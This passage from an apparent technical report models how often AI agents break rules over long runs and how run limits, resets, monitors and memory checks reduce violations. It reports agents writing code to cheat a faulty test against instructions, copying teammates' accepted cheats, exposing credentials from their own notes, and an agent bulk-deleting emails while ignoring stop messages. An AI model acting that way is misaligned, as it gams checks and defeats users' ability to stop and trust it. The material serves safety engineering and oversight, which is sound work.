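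### When the hazard rises during a run

Suppose context drift makes the office agent's hazard 0.0005 + 0.00001t at step t. When hazards are small, the chance of a clean run is approximately e raised to minus their sum. The run therefore has to end before the hazards add up to L = −ln(1 − r), which is 0.0513 for a 5% limit. If the hazard is a + bt, the sum over n steps is about an + bn²/2. Setting this equal to L and solving for n gives

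n = [√(a² + 2bL) − a]/b

For this agent the formula gives about 63 steps, and adding up the hazards step by step gives a limit of 62. An operator who assumed that the hazard stayed at 0.0005 would allow 102 steps, and 9.8% of runs that long would contain a violation.

Short tests would probably miss the rise. In a thousand runs of 20 steps, this agent would break a rule in only about 12, too few to show that the hazard had grown from 0.0005 to 0.0007.

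### Limits by task type

In the mixture of jobs used earlier, 90% have a hazard of 0.0005 and 10% have a hazard of 0.02. A single limit of 24 steps would keep the overall share of runs with a violation just under 5%. But 38% of the risky jobs would have a violation, compared with 1.2% of the ordinary jobs. Separate 5% limits would allow 102 steps for the ordinary jobs and 2 for the risky ones.

An agent can do little in two steps, so the operator would have to give the risky jobs to a person or remove the agent's permission to delete files. The same would apply to the research and communication tasks in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study, where every run had a labelled violation.

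Setting a separate limit for each task type takes more data. A record of 20 first violations in 10,000 steps supports a limit of 17 steps, but if those violations and steps are spread evenly over ten task types, the data for each type support a limit of only 8. Separate limits therefore make sense only for types that differ widely in risk and that the operator can recognise before a run starts. A frailty model can reduce the drop in the limits by sharing data between types.

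### Beyond the longest observed run

A run limit should not exceed the run lengths in the data, because the hazard may change at lengths nobody has tested. In the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5's hazard per opportunity without a reminder of the rule was about 1% after a short history and 12.4% after a long one. A limit based on the short histories would allow five opportunities while keeping the chance of a violation below 5%, but after the long history a single opportunity exceeds 5%. Their lower bound on the chance of a violation also applies when the hazard stays above a fixed level only beyond some context length, and short tests may never reach that length.

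A curve that fits the tested run lengths may not predict the risk of longer runs. Suppose 18% of the office agent's 100-step runs and 55% of its 400-step runs contain a violation. A Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses for task success, can both match these figures exactly, but they predict different violation rates for longer runs.

| Run length | Runs with a violation, Weibull | Runs with a violation, log-logistic |
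|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 18% | 18% |
| 400 steps | 55% | 55% |
| 1,600 steps | 96% | 87% |
| 4,000 steps | 99.97% | 95% |

At 4,000 steps, the log-logistic curve predicts over a hundred times as many clean runs as the Weibull curve. But when the observed risk is low, the two curves can agree well beyond the data. If 1% of runs have a violation by step 50 and 2% by step 100, the curves reach 5% at steps 252 and 254. This agreement is only weak evidence that such a limit is safe, because neither curve allows for a sudden jump in risk.

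The same difficulty arises in research on task success. Hamilton (2026) found that Weibull and logistic fits to METR's data were nearly identical at success rates from 20% to 80%, but at rates around 99.9% the Weibull fit gave horizons 10 to 100 times shorter than the logistic fit. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the two at those rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's data also included no task longer than 30 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to that limit in March 2026, METR found that reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

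The relationship between task length and difficulty can also change across the range of lengths in a dataset. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily at most other lengths. An analyst who had only the 2-to-30-minute tasks would have concluded that length hardly matters.

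Step-by-step logs are more useful than these data when the limit is short, because the log of every 400-step run includes its first 25 steps. The operator can therefore read a 25-step limit from a life table without choosing a curve. In the office example, the log-logistic curve would give a limit of 31 steps instead of 25, and a few thousand runs would show which limit is closer to the true one.

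A published time horizon cannot be used as a limit on run length. It concerns task failure rather than rule violations, and METR (2026) warns that it is not the length of time an AI system can work independently.

### From one run to a thousand

A 5% limit applies to each run, so an operator who starts 1,000 runs at the limit should expect about 50 to contain a violation. After 14 runs, the chance that at least one contained a violation is over half. To keep that chance at 5% across 1,000 runs of 25 steps, the hazard would have to be about 0.000002 per step, a thousandth of the office agent's.

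If the runs are independent, the number with a violation will usually be between 36 and 64. But runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. These figures are for task outcomes, but an ambiguous rule could similarly make repeated runs tend to all break the rule or all follow it.

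Agreement between runs leaves the expected 50 unchanged but widens the range around it. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of runs with a violation is

Nr(1 − r)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of runs and r is the chance of a violation in each. With ρ = 0.1, a value METR tried in one of its models of repeated attempts at a task, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 69. If the risk follows a beta distribution, as in that model, there is about a 12% chance that none of the 1,000 runs has a violation and a one-in-six chance that more than 100 do.

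*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden factor decides every attempt. For the office agent, this could be a badly worded approval policy, with a 5% chance that the agent misreads it and breaks the rule in all 1,000 runs, and a 95% chance that it does so in none. Checking the first few runs before starting the rest would greatly limit the damage from a shared fault like this, but would do little about violations that occur independently.

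Runs can also affect one another through files they leave behind. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied dangerous tasks with k stages, where an agent makes B attempts and each attempt has a small chance p of passing the next stage. If a failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task is roughly Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

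For example, suppose the office agent can delete a protected ledger only by first switching off a check, and each step has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chance of deleting the ledger is about 0.2% if the check is restored after every failure and 1.7% if it stays off. An operator whose runs share a workspace should therefore limit the combined risk of those runs.

### Limiting opportunities, and the cost of short runs

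A limit on steps stops an agent that is only reading files as soon as one that is deleting them. In the version of the office job where only 40 of 400 steps involve a possible deletion, a limit of 25 opportunities to delete would allow about 250 steps of work, at the same risk as 25 steps that each involve a possible deletion. Software can enforce this limit by counting delete calls, if it also recognises other ways of deleting a file, such as a terminal command. A separate limit on context length is still useful, because the hazard at each opportunity may rise as the context grows.

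Operators can also reduce the risk at each opportunity. Shen and colleagues built STAR-Guard, which puts relevant rules back into the current context and checks each proposed action against them before it runs. With it, GPT-5.5 completed no task unsafely in 103 scenarios, each repeated five times. By the 58-to-1 rule, 103 clean scenarios support a 5% limit of only one opportunity per run. The true risk may be far lower, and a fixed check adds confidence about the rules it covers, but the test results alone can't justify a longer limit.

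Short limits also have drawbacks. The software repairs that Rahman and colleagues studied averaged 28 steps, so a 25-step limit would leave many unfinished. The agent also has to read its instructions and find its place at the start of each run. If that takes 10 steps, a 25-step limit leaves 15 for the task, and 300 steps of work would take 20 runs and 500 steps in total. If the opening steps have the same hazard as the rest, 0.002 per step, the expected number of violations rises from 0.62 for one 310-step run to 1.0 for the 20 short runs.

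If a person must approve each continuation, frequent stops may also weaken the review, so a longer limit might lead to more careful decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. About 17% of testers blocked it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

### Limits and budgets in use

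Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a limit based on blocked actions. In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, a classifier checks tool calls and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user for approval.

The threshold of three blocks in a row is reached mainly when blocks cluster, while the threshold of twenty blocks limits the total even when they are spread out. If every action had a constant 5% chance of being blocked, an agent would take 400 actions on average to reach twenty blocks and about 8,400 to reach three in a row. If each block instead raised the chance of another to 50%, a quarter of first blocks would lead directly to three in a row. A blocked action isn't always a violation, and the classifier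 misses some dangerous actions. It blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment with human testers.

Some tools use an error budget, the amount of failure a team will accept over a period. The example configuration for *agent-sre*, an open-source toolkit, sets a 95% target for task success over 24 hours and a 5% error budget. A team could apply the same idea to violations, but should consider the number of runs when choosing the percentage, since a 5% budget would allow violations in 50 of 1,000 runs.

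A budget can also apply within a run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that estimates the tail risk of each proposed action, meaning the harm in its worst plausible outcomes, and compares it with what remains of the run's budget. If the risk exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and asks the agent for an alternative. After several failed attempts (three, for example), it gives a safe fallback response and ends the run.

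A simpler rule for the office agent would be to cap the total hazard of each run. To keep the chance of a violation within 5%, the cap would be 0.0513. If reading a file adds nothing to the total, deleting a duplicate adds 0.0005 and deleting a ledger adds 0.01, the agent could delete about 100 duplicates or 5 ledgers before stopping. Within that cap, the run can be as long as the work requires, but the 5% limit depends on accurate hazard estimates. If the true hazards are twice as high, nearly 10% of runs that reach the cap will contain a violation.

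## Clearing the context and stopping a run

If a limit on run length ends a run before the job is finished, the operator can reset the agent and continue the job in a fresh context. The operator can also reset the agent after a detected violation. Whether a reset reduces violations depends on what causes the hazard.

### Splitting a 400-step job

Suppose the operator divides the office agent's 400-step job into equal parts, with a reset between them. Each reset keeps the approval rule and a list of the remaining files, removes every influence of the earlier context, and takes no extra steps. The table shows the results under the earlier models and under a falling hazard chosen so that one 400-step run has a 55% chance of a violation.

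| Model | Measure | One run | Four parts | Sixteen parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Chance of any violation | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Two states, no recovery | Expected violations | 6.8 | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| Self-exciting, fading jumps | Expected violations | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Minor deviations raise the serious hazard | Chance of a serious violation | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Context drift (0.0005 plus 0.00001 per step) | Chance of any violation | 63% | 33% | 22% |
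| Falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.6) | Chance of any violation | 55% | 75% | 91% |

In the two-state model, each reset returns the agent to the clean state. This lowers the expected number of violations but not the chance of a first one. Resets help less if a violation's effect fades on its own within about 20 steps.

Under context drift, resets make a first violation less likely. But even a reset before every step would leave an 18% chance of a violation, since this agent's hazard never falls below 0.0005. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation eventually becomes certain, but note that their proof may not apply if the context is reset. It still applies to this agent if the work never ends, because of that minimum hazard.

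If the hazard falls during a run, each reset sends the agent back to its riskiest period. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the total hazard over n steps is proportional to n^0.6, so using resets to split a run into four equal parts multiplies its total hazard by 4 × (1/4)^0.6, or about 1.7.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes how such a fall might arise. People emailed an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret file. When a batch began with obvious attacks, the assistant became more suspicious of the later emails, so Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context to keep the test fair. An operator who cared only about safety might have kept the earlier emails in context. The secret never leaked in more than 6,000 attempts, so the experiment can't show whether the resets raised the risk.

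The hazard may also appear to fall only because some jobs are riskier than others, in which case resets do no harm. In the 90–10 mixture of ordinary and risky jobs, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.56 even though every job's hazard was constant. An operator who applied the fitted curve to each job would expect splitting a run into four parts, with a reset between them, to raise the chance of a violation from 26% to 43%, but it would stay at 26%.

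Resets also add set-up steps. If each reset adds 10, a job split into sixteen parts takes 550 steps in total. Under constant hazard, this raises the chance of a violation from 55% to 67%. In the two-state model, the expected number of violations rises from 1.25 to 2.0, and splitting the job further raises it again, to 2.3 with forty parts.

### Acting on a detected violation

Instead of resetting on a schedule, the operator can reset the agent or end the job when a monitor detects a violation. The table shows both rules applied to the two-state model, assuming the monitor checks each action immediately and its misses are independent.

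| Share of violations detected | Expected violations, reset and continue | Expected violations, end the job |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 0% | 6.8 | 6.8 |

With a monitor that catches 90% of violations, resetting after each detection leaves fewer violations than splitting the job into sixteen parts with scheduled resets between them, and it averages less than one reset per job. Neither rule affects the chance of a first violation, so neither can replace scheduled resets under context drift.

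Ending the job leads to fewer expected violations than resetting only because the agent does less work. With perfect detection, the agent completes an average of 276 of the 400 steps and leaves 55% of jobs unfinished. Its violation rate is still 0.002 per step. If another agent with the same hazard finishes the job, the expected number of violations goes back to 0.80. Ending the job makes more sense when a person can take over or when the task has no permitted solution.

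Missed detections lead to more violations if they are concentrated in certain jobs. Suppose the monitor catches every violation in 90% of jobs but none in the other 10%, perhaps because it misreads the approval policy there. It still catches 90% of first violations, but the expected number of violations with resets rises from 0.88 to 1.4. Late alerts also add violations, about 2.5 for a 50-step delay in the violated state.

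False alarms do much less harm if an alarm triggers a reset than if it ends the job. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a 400-step job would have about four unnecessary resets. If each reset takes 10 set-up steps, these resets would add about 0.08 expected violations in total. If the first alarm ended the job, fewer than 2% of jobs would finish.

The operator may not know whether violations escalate. With 100 steps left after a violation, a reset that takes 10 extra steps raises the expected number of violations by 0.02 if the hazard is constant, and lowers it by about 4.2 if the agent is in the permanent violated state. A reset is therefore worthwhile even if the operator thinks there is only a 1% chance of escalation this strong, provided the reset keeps the rule in the context and doesn't lose important work.

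### Evidence from clearing the history

Sinha and colleagues tested a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, with Gemma3 12B on their running-sum task. They measured arithmetic errors, not rule violations. With smaller windows, the model kept an accurate total for longer. A smaller window removes old mistakes and shortens the context, so this result alone doesn't show which change helped.

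The window suits a running sum because the model needs only the previous total, the new word and the list of values. Sinha and colleagues caution that a fixed window works only for tasks without long-range dependencies. The office agent may need an approval from 200 steps earlier, and if the window drops it, the agent could break a rule or request approval unnecessarily.

Leaving the mistakes in the context and asking the model to check them worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at every turn, Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new errors while checking. Removing text can also stop useful behavior. When the researchers deleted the step-by-step reasoning from earlier turns, ordinary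 models stopped reasoning altogether.

The most direct evidence on rule violations comes from Vaid, whose agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around it. On the first problem, some agents saw a record containing a teammate's accepted cheat, while others saw an empty record. All the agents then received a second problem with an empty record.

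| Context for the second problem | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7, and with 168 agents in each group, a gap of 7 could be due to chance. This is good evidence that a fresh context removes most of the carry-over, at least for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model tested. But the groups differed in what the agents had seen on the first problem, not in whether they had cheated themselves, so the result combines the effect of a teammate's violation with that of any violation of their own. The two rows also come from separate experiments.

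There is less evidence on resets during long jobs, where *Capable but Unreliable* offers only an untested estimate of the gain in task success.

### Losing the rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces older parts of the context with a summary to make room. Yue said the instruction was lost during compaction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer hosting it.

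Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the full one a "rookie mistake". She had not fully worked out the cause of the deletions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. The case therefore doesn't prove that compaction caused the deletions, but it shows that an operator needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on it obeying a message, such as software that cuts off its access.

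If each reset has a small chance of losing the rule, frequent resets can be worse than occasional ones. Suppose each reset of the office agent has a 2% chance of dropping the approval rule, and an agent that loses the rule has a hazard of 0.05 for the rest of the job. In the two-state model, the expected number of violations is 3.1 if the job is split into four parts and 3.8 if it is split into sixteen. If resets never dropped the rule, sixteen parts would be clearly better. The operator can avoid the problem by keeping the rule in a fixed file and copying it word for word into every new context.

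A summary written to preserve the rules may not prevent violations. Shen and colleagues gave an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B a summary of a long conversation instead of the conversation itself. The model that wrote the summary was told to keep any requirements that might still apply. With the summary, the agent finished more tasks, but the share of all runs in which it finished the task and broke a rule rose from 31.1% to 35.3%. The agent broke a rule in about four in ten of the tasks it finished, with or without the summary.

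STAR-Guard stores each rule outside the conversation when the user first states it, then restores relevant rules and checks actions against them. It does not clear the context, but the stored rules could survive a reset. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring rules alone cut the share of runs that finished by breaking a rule from 31.1% to 4.3%. Checking actions alone cut it to 2.1%, and doing both cut it to 1.9%.

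With the checks, safe completions rose for all seven models, including from 76.3% to 94.0% for GPT-5.5. Shen and colleagues had expected the checks to reduce task completion to some extent, but the share of tasks finished, safely or not, fell clearly only for Llama-3.1-8B, from 28.5% to 17.9%. The checks would probably reduce completion more for many agents in other settings, because in this benchmark STAR-Guard can often carry out a missing first action itself, such as a backup. It can't give a manager's approval, so it would have to block the office agent's deletion until the manager replied.

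### Carrying the cause into the new context

A reset often reloads the same instructions, and those may be causing the violations. In Vaid's experiments, agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, they cheated in 4 of 68. No earlier violation was involved, so clearing the context wouldn't have helped. A reset also won't help if the agent switched off the approval check in an earlier violation and nobody has switched it back on. The RogueHandoff tests suggest that if an agent was about to break a rule, a fresh copy that takes over its unfinished work can complete the violation.

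An agent's notes and logs can preserve a record of its past violations after a reset. In one of Vaid's experiments, 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record listed it as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 copied it when the record listed it as a teammate's.

Long-term memory can bring old material back into a new context. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested office agents with eight kinds of memory, using simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, and real Enron emails. They gave the agents the same requests after different amounts of stored history and compared their answers with those of the same model without memory. An answer counted as a violation if it contained unsafe content, such as leaked private information or an unauthorised commitment, and that content came from memory.

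In the simulated records, memory systems that searched widely through old material led to violations on about 30% to 50% of requests as the history grew. With a memory limited to recent exchanges, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot, so these are stress-test rates. The stored history was ordinary work, so the increase is closer to context drift than to escalation. However, a reset that leaves the memory in place would not remove it.

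Shuffling the stored text left most of the increase in place, which suggests that the amount of text matters more than its order. Memory systems that often returned summaries tended to do worse than those that returned the original text. In one example, a summary combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that kept notes in plain files and had access to passwords and other credentials. In each of 20 software tasks, following the agent's own earlier note could expose a credential. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed more credentials as unrelated notes accumulated. With 20,000 tokens of such notes, GPT-5.4 exposed a credential in about 10% of tasks on one platform and 30% on the other, or two and six cases. These counts are small,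 but they show that an agent can repeat an unsafe procedure because it wrote the procedure down in an earlier session.

A monitor can check what the memory returns before the agent uses it. The best monitor in the study caught 97% of violations in the medical records and 98% in the university records. Its overall scores imply that only about half of its warnings were correct for the medical records, and about 40% for the university records. An operator could respond to a warning by removing the suspicious item or rerunning the request without memory, which would be less disruptive than ending the job.

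In a group, other agents' work can have the same effect. When the shared record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of Vaid's agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Deleting rejected cheats from the record is an obvious step to try, but Vaid did not test whether it would stop this. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

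A clear warning in the new context may help. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat about the faulty test reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note placed above an honest agent's code in the record made almost no difference. An operator should therefore correct any record that presents a violation as acceptable before passing it on.

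### Matching the measure to the cause

An operator can misjudge whether resets work from logs alone, especially if only suspicious runs were reset. Choosing at random which runs to reset gives a better test. Suppose 400-step runs of the agent with context drift reach step 200 without a violation, and the operator resets a random half of them. Over the next 50 steps, about 4% of the reset runs and 13% of the others would have a violation. Around 140 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect this difference. To test for escalation, the operator would instead randomise resets after a detected violation.

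The figures below come from the office examples, with perfect resets and no extra steps.

| Diagnosis | Measure | Expected effect | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Reduce opportunities, or check each risky action; don't rely on resets | Halving the opportunities cuts the chance of any violation from 55% to 33% | Violations per run stay the same |
| Violations make more violations likely | Reset after each detected violation | Expected violations fall from 6.8 to 0.88 with 90% detection; the chance of any stays at 55% | The hazard after a reset stays above that of a new run of the same job |
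| Minor deviations lead to serious violations | Reset after a detected deviation, or on a schedule | Four parts cut the chance of a serious violation from 45% to 27% | Serious violations remain as common, or follow no deviation |
| Context drift | Reset at a set context length and restate the rules | Four parts cut the chance of any violation from 63% to 33% | Randomly reset runs do no better than the others |
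| Hazard falls during a run | Keep the context, and check early steps more closely | Avoids raising the chance of any violation from 55% to 75% with four parts | Long runs of the same job are no safer in their later steps |
| Some tasks are riskier throughout | Give risky tasks to a person, or remove the permission they misuse | In the 90–10 mixture, removing the risky jobs cuts the share of runs with a violation from 26% to 18% | Violations are just as common in the remaining tasks |
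| Resets drop the rule | Copy the rule from a fixed file into each new context | With sixteen parts and a 2% loss per reset, expected violations fall from 3.8 to 1.25 | Violations become more common just after resets |
| Memory or shared records carry the cause | Remove or correct the harmful entries before the reset | No reliable figure; depends on the model and the record | Runs with the cleaned records still do worse than runs with none |
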